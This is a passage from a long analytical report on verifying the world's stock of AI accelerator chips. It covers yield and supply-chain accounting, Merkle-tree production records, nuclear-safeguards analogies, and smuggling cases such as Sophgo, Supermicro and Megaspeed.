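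The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by only 2 per cent because the model's errors partly cancel out. The gap is larger in computing power. Each Blackwell package counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model falls short of Nvidia's figures by about 0.85 million H100e, or 7 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that the model may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper or used Blackwell prices that were slightly too high.

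The Hopper result is also less independent than it looks. Huang said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million chips. The model gets closer to 4 million because it uses higher prices, and Epoch AI says it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15 per cent error there is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy. Huang's figures are round numbers, so they are not an exact standard.

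In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images of data centres, Amazon's statements about them and analysts' reports. Epoch AI noted in the data that it was "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million. A month later, Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's number, which it now uses instead.

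Google has made no comparable disclosure, so nobody outside the company can test the TPU estimate in this way. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes a partial check, which is to calculate how much memory, packaging and silicon the estimated sales would have required and compare that with what suppliers could provide. Factory records would be better evidence if governments could obtain them.

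### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI now estimates that the stock had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, with more than half of it sold that year. It assumes that only about 16 million was running by then, because chips take time to install. On that assumption, a complete register opened at the end of 2025 would have had to include about 4 million H100e in warehouses and unfinished data centres.

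Bookkeeping mistakes can also distort the total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on 15 April to its separate data on chip ownership. Oracle had its own entry, but Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it counted some of them twice. This added about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the total. The correction brought the ownership data into line with the sales data, which did not have the error. A register that listed each chip by its identifier could catch such double counting automatically.

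The 20 million figure also omits some hardware. Epoch AI thinks that makers it does not track account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which could mean up to 2 million H100e. Meta, for example, has disclosed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably far weaker than an H100. The figure also excludes gaming cards and accelerators sold before 2022, but includes chips that have since failed.

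All these figures stop at the end of 2025, and sales have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about half the total TPU capacity that Epoch AI estimates Google had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has found that sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate holds through 2026, sales for the year will be at least 25 million H100e, and the stock will pass 45 million by the end of the year. These 2026 totals are extrapolations, not published estimates.

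An estimate this uncertain can reveal only large omissions. If every holder in the world had declared its chips at the end of 2025 and the total had come to 19 million H100e, nobody could have said whether the missing million H100e (about 400,000 B200s) had been hidden or had never existed.

### Two estimates for China

China matters especially to a register because export controls have given some Chinese buyers a reason to hide the chips they own. Two writers for the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to estimate the country's computing power on consecutive days, each using a different method, and compared results only after both had finished.

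The first article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total is about 2.8 million (the second article rounds it to 2.7 million), with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

The second article started from the work that China's chips do. ChinaTalk estimated that chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If chips are busy only 55 per cent of the time, the same work needs 431,000. Training new models takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000 after rounding. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 0.20 to get 2.8 million.

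The close match is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, which the writer chose from a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. At 10 per cent the result would be 5.6 million and at 30 per cent 1.9 million, so the method could have matched almost any reasonable count.

The calculation also appears to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work, yet the calculation divides it by the share of chips that are working. The number of working chips would be the 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing that sum by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

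The two totals cover different things. The first includes chips rented abroad, while the second comes from dividing by the share of chips that China has bought. Without the rented chips, the first total falls to 1.8 million. The second writer acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

ChinaTalk's count is not an independent check on Epoch AI either, because it takes its figures for Huawei and for most legal imports from Epoch AI's data. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records, a more independent source, to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e would be 9 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. The two shares cover different periods, so their similarity offers only rough support.

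An inspector would have trouble using any of these numbers to challenge a Chinese declaration. ChinaTalk's ranges for chips inside the country add up to a total of between about 1.1 million and about 3 million H100e. Much of the spread comes from smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China declared 1.2 million, the public evidence could not disprove it.

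### How nuclear inspectors reconstructed the past

The IAEA faced the same problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The inspectors had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, describes how they used the enrichment plant's old operating records to calculate how much it could have produced. After investigating some apparent discrepancies, the agency found the declared amounts consistent with its calculations.

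The South African government had kept the records and let inspectors read them. A chip register could draw on similar records from holders, such as purchase orders, delivery notes and electricity bills from 2022 onwards. But this would work only for holders who wanted to prove their honesty, and even in South Africa's case the IAEA could say only that the declaration fitted the evidence, not that it was complete.

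North Korea was less cooperative. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration, which included about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant. Plutonium changes in composition as it ages, so laboratories could estimate when the separation had taken place, and they found signs of several operations over several years. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste from reprocessing. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium it had left out.

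Chips offer no equivalent of those samples, because an accelerator removed from a building leaves no residue for a laboratory to date. Inspectors might find empty racks or an unusually large power connection, but neither would show how many chips had been there or where they went.

Even with full access to its own records, the United States could not account for all of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium. *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (Department of Energy, 1996) reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 1994, and listed 2.8 tonnes as "inventory differences", the department's term for material unaccounted for (MUF). A 2012 update reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes. *Highly Enriched Uranium: Striking a Balance*, which the department finished in 2001 and released in 2006, reported a gap of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 up to September 1996.

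By the IAEA's definitions, 2.8 tonnes of plutonium is 350 significant quantities and 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 is 128. The department's explanations for the gaps include poor early measurements, recording errors and material stuck in equipment. The gaps do not mean that anyone stole the material. Of these causes, only recording errors would be a serious problem for a chip account, but they can be large. The Oracle mistake alone came to 5 per cent of the estimated chip stock, while the entire plutonium gap was 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the country had acquired.

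### Waiting for old chips to matter less

One response to an unreliable opening inventory is to wait. If the register records every new chip and the world's stock keeps growing, the chips that predate the register will become a small share of the total. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and no chips wear out, the old chips' share after n years is 1/gⁿ.

| Years after the register opens | Stock grows 2.5 times a year | Stock doubles every year | Stock grows 1.5 times a year |
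|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 13% |

Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 is the growth of quarterly sales, not of the stock, but this makes little difference. If 10 million of a stock of 20 million H100e arrived in the past year, and yearly sales then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the next three years will add about 244 million, and the original 20 million will be 7.6 per cent of the total.

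The result depends much more on whether growth continues. Growth has already slowed since 2023, when sales rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the stock grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the old chips would still make up 30 per cent of it after three years.

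Adding new chips reduces the old chips' share of the total stock, but not their number. Suppose that holders failed to declare 5 per cent of a 20 million H100e opening stock, or 1 million H100e. After three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would have about 312 million H100e, and the hidden chips would make up 0.3 per cent of it. They could still secretly run as many AI systems as on the day the register opened. Their number falls only as they fail, and Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years.

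By then, unregistered new chips might be a larger gap in the register than the hidden old ones. The world would have added about 292 million H100e since the start. If one in every 300 units of that new computing power went unregistered, almost another million H100e would be missing from the register.

Postponing the register until better records are available would therefore leave more chips to account for when it opens. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Nvidia and Google add up to about 1.6 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2023. A register opened then would have started with little more than that, apart from older chips and those from smaller makers. One opened two years later would have had to account for 20 million H100e.

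## Counting chips as they are made

New production, part of X in the balance equation, is the term inspectors could know best, because every new accelerator comes from one of a few factories that already track it for commercial reasons. The count is still not simple, because a chip factory starts with blank discs of silicon and its operator can't predict exactly how many working processors they will yield.

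### From blank wafer to finished package

A factory such as TSMC's starts with wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. They usually travel through the plant in lots of 25 while machines print dozens of copies of the same circuit, called dies, on each one. At this stage the operator knows how many wafers are in the plant and how many have broken, but not how many working dies they hold.

The number of useful dies on a wafer is uncertain until wafer test. A machine lowers fine probes onto each die, runs electrical checks and stores the result against the die's position. The stored results, called a wafer map, provide a list of the useful dies. The factory also writes each die's electronic chip ID at this point.

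A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mounts the result on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Finally, a test plant runs each package at full speed and sorts the packages by quality.

| Step | What the operator counts | What it scraps | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
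| Wafer start | Blank wafers and lots | Broken or spoiled wafers | Chip factory |
| Wafer test | Dies, by position and result | Nothing yet; failures are only marked | Chip factory or test contractor, often with a copy for the designer |
| Dicing | Good dies picked from the wafer | Failed dies and edge pieces | Chip factory or packaging plant |
| Packaging | Dies, HBM stacks and substrates used | Failed packages, including the good parts inside | Packaging plant; parts suppliers record their own shipments |
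| Final test | Finished packages, by model and grade | Packages that fail | Test plant and chip designer |

Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator. If processor wafers took as long, a factory that started 20,000 wafers a month would have 100,000 unfinished ones at any time. An inspector should count these as wafers and convert them to dies only after wafer test. If the records used an expected number of dies instead, an ordinary month of low yield would look like theft.

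### How many dies come from a wafer

The die in Nvidia's H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700, enough for 86.8 such dies if none of it went to waste, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the loss at the edge, where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of the die:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

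The formula gives 80 dies per wafer for the 665.61 mm² die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, also estimates roughly 80.

Not all 63 will work. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall at random, so that the share of dies with no defect is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is now in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The table applies this to the 814 mm² die.

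| Defects per cm² | Share of dies with no defect | Defect-free dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 28 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.26 | 12% | 8 |

The second row is close to the yield CSIS reports for Nvidia's move to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, when about 41.5 per cent of its dies were free of defects. The last row uses the defect density from an Epoch AI example, in which a factory with a 70 per cent yield on small phone chips would have a yield of only 12 per cent on an 800 mm² die.

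Designers can sell many of the imperfect dies too. Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips and blows tiny fuses to disconnect faulty parts. Suppose there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre and four out of five (an invented proportion) land in parts that Nvidia can switch off. Each die then has an average of 0.16 fatal defects instead of 0.81, and 85 per cent of dies have no fatal defects. Of the 63 dies, 28 are perfect, about 26 are saleable with parts switched off, and 9 are scrap.

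So "yield" can mean 44 per cent or 85 per cent for the same wafer. This ambiguity may explain a disagreement over SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 per cent, while CSIS's industry sources maintained that it was 20 per cent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work only at reduced performance, for which Huawei has few customers. A wafer of 80 dies would yield 32 dies at 40 per cent and 16 at 20 per cent.

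A register should record each die as fully working, reduced in performance or dead. It should keep counting the reduced dies even if nobody wants to buy them, because a slow die that a company regards as scrap could still run AI software once packaged.

### What a false yield could hide

Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers, each with 63 candidate dies, and sells only the perfect ones. If 44 per cent are good but the operator reports 43 per cent, the account is short by

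100,000 × 63 × 0.01 = 63,000 dies

That is enough for 63,000 H100s, or half as many accelerators of a two-die design. An outsider with a yield model would not notice the loss, because a rise in defect density from 0.100 to 0.103 per square centimetre would lower the yield by the same amount, and nobody outside the plant knows the density that precisely. If inspectors had only the number of wafers and a typical yield, a thief at a chip factory could hide small losses within the margin of error, as a thief at a plutonium plant can.

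The factory tests every die, so it can calculate its yield instead of estimating it, by dividing the number of passes in the wafer maps by the number of dies. A few borderline dies might pass one day and fail the next, but 63,000 missing dies would mean that somebody had marked good dies as failures or left whole wafers out of the records. Since each wafer holds about 28 good dies, somebody would have to leave out about 2,250 wafers to hide that many dies the second way. An inspector therefore has to determine whether the records were falsified, and can't do that with statistics on measurement error.

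Inspectors could test the records against the rejected dies if the factory kept the rejects until inspection. In this example there should be about 3.6 million rejects, including the 63,000 good dies with false entries. If someone had taken the good dies, the reject pile would be 63,000 short. If the good dies were still in the pile, about 1.75 per cent of the rejects would work, and retesting a random 200 would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. A thief could replace the stolen dies with broken silicon from elsewhere, so inspectors would also have to compare chip IDs, at least on rejects whose IDs were still readable.

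### Comparing chips with the parts they need

Inspectors can also compare output with inputs. A Blackwell package needs two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one substrate, plus time on a packaging line. Whichever of these runs out first limits how many packages can be made.

Suppose the memory makers deliver 8 million stacks to a packaging plant, enough for a million packages at eight per package. The plant reports 940,000 finished packages and 50,000 failures, and has no stacks left in storage. That leaves 80,000 stacks unexplained. If 20,000 dies and 10,000 substrates are also missing, somebody has probably built 10,000 accelerators without reporting them. If only the memory is missing, it may have gone to another chipmaker.

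Inspectors can check a packaging plant's output against its suppliers' records because those records are held by different companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for advanced HBM, and other firms supply the substrates. A plant that hid 10,000 accelerators would have to get several suppliers to falsify their shipment records, or invent enough failed packages to account for the parts. Inspectors would therefore need to see the failed packages before accepting the plant's count of them.

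Packaging capacity gives only an upper limit on chip production, since a line may stand idle, but it can help with estimates. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI considers this quite consistent with Amazon's later disclosure, though its own first estimate was far higher than Amazon's disclosure indicated. One good forecast doesn't prove the method, but packaging orders are more direct evidence of chip production than satellite photographs of buildings.

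Huawei provides a real example, though the figures are uncertain. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of American export controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million packages.

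Epoch AI uses the same stockpile to estimate what Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Its calculation, converted here from gigabytes to stacks, runs as follows:

1. Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It finished about 300,000 older 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. These contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. Only 80 per cent of packages survived assembly, so Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks.
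4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks could go into 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

The estimate is sensitive to the packaging yield, which CSIS's sources put at roughly 75 per cent for the 910C. If that figure is used in both places, the remaining stacks would make 215,000 working chips instead of 280,000. Factory records of failed packages would show the actual yield, but Huawei has not published them.

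Memory records can also be false. Patel and colleagues report that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. A memory maker's books would have shown the stacks going into another company's product. Epoch AI treats the firms' involvement in smuggling as an allegation and calls its own estimate of smuggled HBM "highly speculative".

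A chip designer can avoid the HBM check by using different memory. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, unless Huawei got more foreign HBM, it would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025, and fewer than a million. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Half of these are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower memory related to the kind in phones. Inspectors who counted only HBM stacks would have missed about 750,000 accelerators, so an input check needs updating whenever chip designs change.

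### A production record that nobody can secretly rewrite

Factory records are useful only if nobody alters them later. nacicankaya, who wants TSMC to publish a fingerprint of its chip-ID records, worries that insiders could alter them. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. Someone with similar access might also erase the entries for smuggled chips.

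The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short code. It relies on a hash function, which turns any record into a string of fixed length. The same record always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second record that gives the same string.

For eight chips, TSMC would hash each chip's record to get eight strings. It would join these in pairs and hash each pair to get four strings, then repeat this to get two and finally one, called the root. If somebody changed the third chip's record, its hash would change, and so would the hash of its pair, the hash of its group of four and the root.

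TSMC would publish only the root, with a new one whenever it added a batch of chips, and could keep the batch sizes secret. If police seized a smuggled accelerator, TSMC could show them the chip's record and three other hashes from the tree. The police could then compute the root and compare it with the published one. For 20 million chips, they would need about 25 hashes. TSMC should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because chip IDs follow a predictable pattern and someone who saw a neighbouring chip's hash could otherwise guess the record it came from.

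Once the root is public, if anyone deletes, edits or backdates an entry, TSMC's list will no longer produce the same root. The mismatch shows up only when somebody rebuilds the tree from the full list or asks for proof about a particular chip, so inspectors would have to run these checks regularly. The method is well tested. Browser makers rely on it to keep public logs of website security certificates, which have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

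The root can't prove that the original list was complete. If TSMC had left 63,000 dies out before publishing, the root would match the shortened list. nacicankaya considers this threat contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and without any whistleblower noticing. That is a fair answer for chips already made, but it is weaker for future production, since anyone planning to hide chips would know about the root and keep them off the list from the start.

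TSMC could narrow this gap by listing every die position on every wafer, whether or not the die passed its test. Each wafer of H100 dies would then have 63 entries, and a missing one would be obvious. To hide good dies, a cheat would have to list them as failures or leave out entire wafers. An accelerator found running with the ID of a "failed" die would expose the false listing, and a comparison with the supply of blank wafers might expose the missing wafers.

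### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

The best-known failure in AI chip production so far involved a customer that was allegedly a front. In 2020, American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, later ordered chips from TSMC. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die inside. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which relays Reuters reporting, the die reportedly matched Sophgo's order, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*, Sophgo replied that it obeyed all legal requirements and had no direct business links with Huawei.

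Nobody has published an official count of the dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei now had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The difference of 900,000 dies would be enough for 450,000 two-die 910Cs, or about 340,000 after packaging losses of 25 per cent. At about 0.77 H100e each, these would have roughly half the computing power of all the accelerators that Huawei is thought to have made in 2025.

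TSMC could presumably give the exact figure, since it made the dies and invoiced for them. Its production account would have balanced, and so would a register that required both sides to confirm each handover, because Sophgo could truthfully have confirmed that the dies had arrived. nacicankaya cites a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs a chip's ID as it passes the chip on. Investigators could have used those signatures to identify Sophgo, but not to learn in advance where the dies were going next.

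A laboratory exposed the scheme by taking a chip apart. With a complete ID record, inspectors could then have traced the die more quickly to its production lot and from there to the order. They could also have asked Sophgo to show them some of its 2 million dies, or the products it had made with them.

In January 2025 the American government adopted a list of approved chip designers. CSIS thinks this will probably stop shell companies from ordering advanced AI chips, but warns that an approved company might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting network switches and ordinary server processors from TSMC through shell companies in September 2025, but do not claim that it was still getting accelerators.

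### Chinese production outside any shared ledger

Chinese factories do not report to any register that other governments could check, so outsiders have to estimate their output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90 per cent interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). For 2026, its median estimate is 1.5 million packages, or 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to make, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the intervals.

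The interval for 2025 is probably too narrow. It depends mainly on SemiAnalysis's count of about 800,000 packages, which Epoch AI prefers because it is the most detailed. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C, which would be about 390,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates, below the interval. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 packages, although Epoch AI suspects it leaves out chips with foreign parts.

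Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is a listed company and reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. A proper declaration might look similar. Unless Cambricon used or scrapped some units itself, its stock should have grown by 10,237, which an inspector could check in its warehouse. The figures cover all its products, so Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate that 7,200 of the units sold were cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 in 2026.

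The 2026 estimates are less certain because the supply of memory is in doubt. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese HBM will go into 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators that year. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei designs its own but hasn't revealed who makes it. Sources in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* say that Chinese firms increasingly buy HBM on the grey market for several times the normal price. Huawei has raised the price of its 950DT, which needs HBM, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. These prices suggest that HBM is still scarce, but an inspector can't use them to work out how many stacks have arrived.

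### Could a country hide a chip factory?

The other possibility is an undeclared factory. A large one would be hard to conceal, since it needs huge clean rooms, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialised machines from a small number of suppliers. Outsiders have already spotted plants whose ownership is unclear. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs, partly through shell companies. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. An account that relied on SMIC's figures alone would miss these plants' output.

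Records of equipment sales could help inspectors find such plants, although buyers can lie about machines as well as chips. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools by promising to make only older kinds of chip and denying any connection with Huawei. The tools then went to SMIC's most advanced factory. Foreign sales records will also cover less of the equipment as Chinese companies learn to build more of it themselves.

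A secret production line would not have to be large. Suppose one processed 1,000 wafers a month, a fiftieth of the 7-nanometre capacity that SMIC was aiming for by the end of 2025. At 16 good dies per wafer, two dies per package and a packaging yield of 75 per cent, each year it would produce 72,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 55,000 H100e, and use nearly 770,000 HBM stacks, which might reveal the line.

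Huawei's newer design, the Ascend 950, would make such a line more productive and harder to detect. It uses two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm². Epoch AI believes Huawei chose the smaller dies to improve yield. At the defect density implied by SMIC's 20 per cent yield on the larger die, 38 per cent of the smaller dies would work, giving about 54 working dies per wafer. The same 1,000 wafers a month would produce about 240,000 accelerators a year, or 120,000 H100e. If these were the 950PR version, they would need no HBM.

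Hiding those wafers in a declared factory would probably be easier than building a secret one. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, many of them for phones. An operator could therefore list 1,000 wafers of accelerators as phone chips and change its totals by less than 2 per cent. An inspector with access to the wafers could tell them apart, because a wafer holds about 460 phone chips of 137 mm² but only about 140 Ascend 950 dies.

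## Sale, shipment and resale

When a finished accelerator leaves the test plant, the register lists it once, under one holder. It may then pass from the chip designer to a server maker, a distributor, a cloud company and eventually a second-hand buyer over the next few years. Each sale is a removal (Y) in the seller's account and an addition (X) in the buyer's, so a truthfully reported sale leaves the world total unchanged. An accelerator drops out of the accounts when the buyer or seller files a false report, or when neither reports the sale.

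Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from smuggling cases. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and traders have made large profits by sending them there through third countries. These cases show how many chips can leave the record, but none of those described below involves a secret digital mind.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese register could list every chip smuggled into the country. Those chips would still be missing from the records of the countries that sold them.

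### What each handover leaves on record

Each handover leaves two records, the sender's and the recipient's, and any gap between them is called a shipper–receiver difference. The missing goods may still be in transit, a clerk may have overlooked them, or someone may have stolen them on the way. Neither company can hide the difference alone, because each keeps its own record.

The unit of counting changes along the route, which creates more differences.

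| Handover | Sender's record | Recipient's record | Innocent cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server maker | Packages or boards shipped | Boards accepted | The server maker rejected faulty boards |
| Server maker to distributor | Servers, by serial number | Servers or pallets received | Goods are still in transit |
| Distributor to cloud company | Servers invoiced | Servers installed | Spares are in a storeroom |
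| Cloud company to second-hand buyer | Boards written off and sold | Boards that work | The buyer did not log the dead ones |

Nvidia's published accounts can't replace these records. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location instead of the goods' destination. If a company in Singapore pays for servers delivered to Malaysia, Nvidia's accounts list the revenue under Singapore.

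A server maker's own records can show which customer received a particular machine. In late 2026 a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, its Taiwanese maker, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally as a sample in late 2025, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations.

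Gigabyte's records identified the last legal handover only after somebody had found the rack, and they could not have revealed the later move. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* explains that Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, although it has required one to re-export them since July 2025. Malaysia therefore had no matching list. After the discovery, the Malaysian trade minister urged Nvidia to tell his government who its Malaysian buyers were.

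### When the recipient signs and ships the goods on

A recipient can also truthfully sign for the goods and then secretly send them elsewhere, as Sophgo allegedly did with TSMC's dies. American prosecutors allege that this happened on a large scale with finished servers made by Supermicro.

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro allegedly shipped the servers to Taiwan and then on to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

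Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million worth would contain about 16,000 chips.

If the allegations are true, Supermicro's shipments matched Company-1's receipts at every step, so the shipper–receiver difference was zero and the false figure was the physical inventory (PE). The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the servers to deceive Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, a surveillance camera filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the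 copies.

Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge the company.

Other cases are smaller but follow similar routes. Singapore prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers from the firm Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 74 servers with Blackwell chips. One of the nine worked for Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

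*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a fake property company allegedly got 400 A100s into China before law enforcement stopped two further attempts. In another case, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million through false buyers in Thailand, but a company's compliance checks blocked the purchase. The second case shows that ordinary commercial checks catch some smugglers, but it doesn't show what share they catch.

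### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported and 86,000 catalogued

The closest public equivalent to a material balance for AI chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

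MUF = (0 + 136,000 − 0) − 86,000 = 50,000

The gap is 37 per cent of the book inventory, but several terms in this balance are uncertain. The opening stock is zero because the company was new. Removals are counted as zero only because no figure is public, and Megaspeed may have legally resold or returned some chips. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath, while the 86,000 comes from site visits that may have taken place before the last deliveries arrived. If 10,000 chips arrived after the visits, the gap would be 40,000. Other chips may have been stored at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

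The two figures may also use different definitions of a GPU. If the import figure counted dies and Nvidia counted packages, 50,000 two-die Blackwells and 36,000 single-die chips would appear as 136,000 on one list and 86,000 on the other. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, so the numbers could fit. The match may well be a coincidence, but an auditor would need to rule out a difference in definitions before calling the 50,000 missing.

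Nvidia's statements have not settled the question. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials* reports that in 2025 Nvidia first said all of Megaspeed's hardware was where it should be. After further questions, it said it had identified "substantially" all of it. In late 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". A count of every deployed GPU would supply the physical inventory, but not the number of GPUs Megaspeed should have had.

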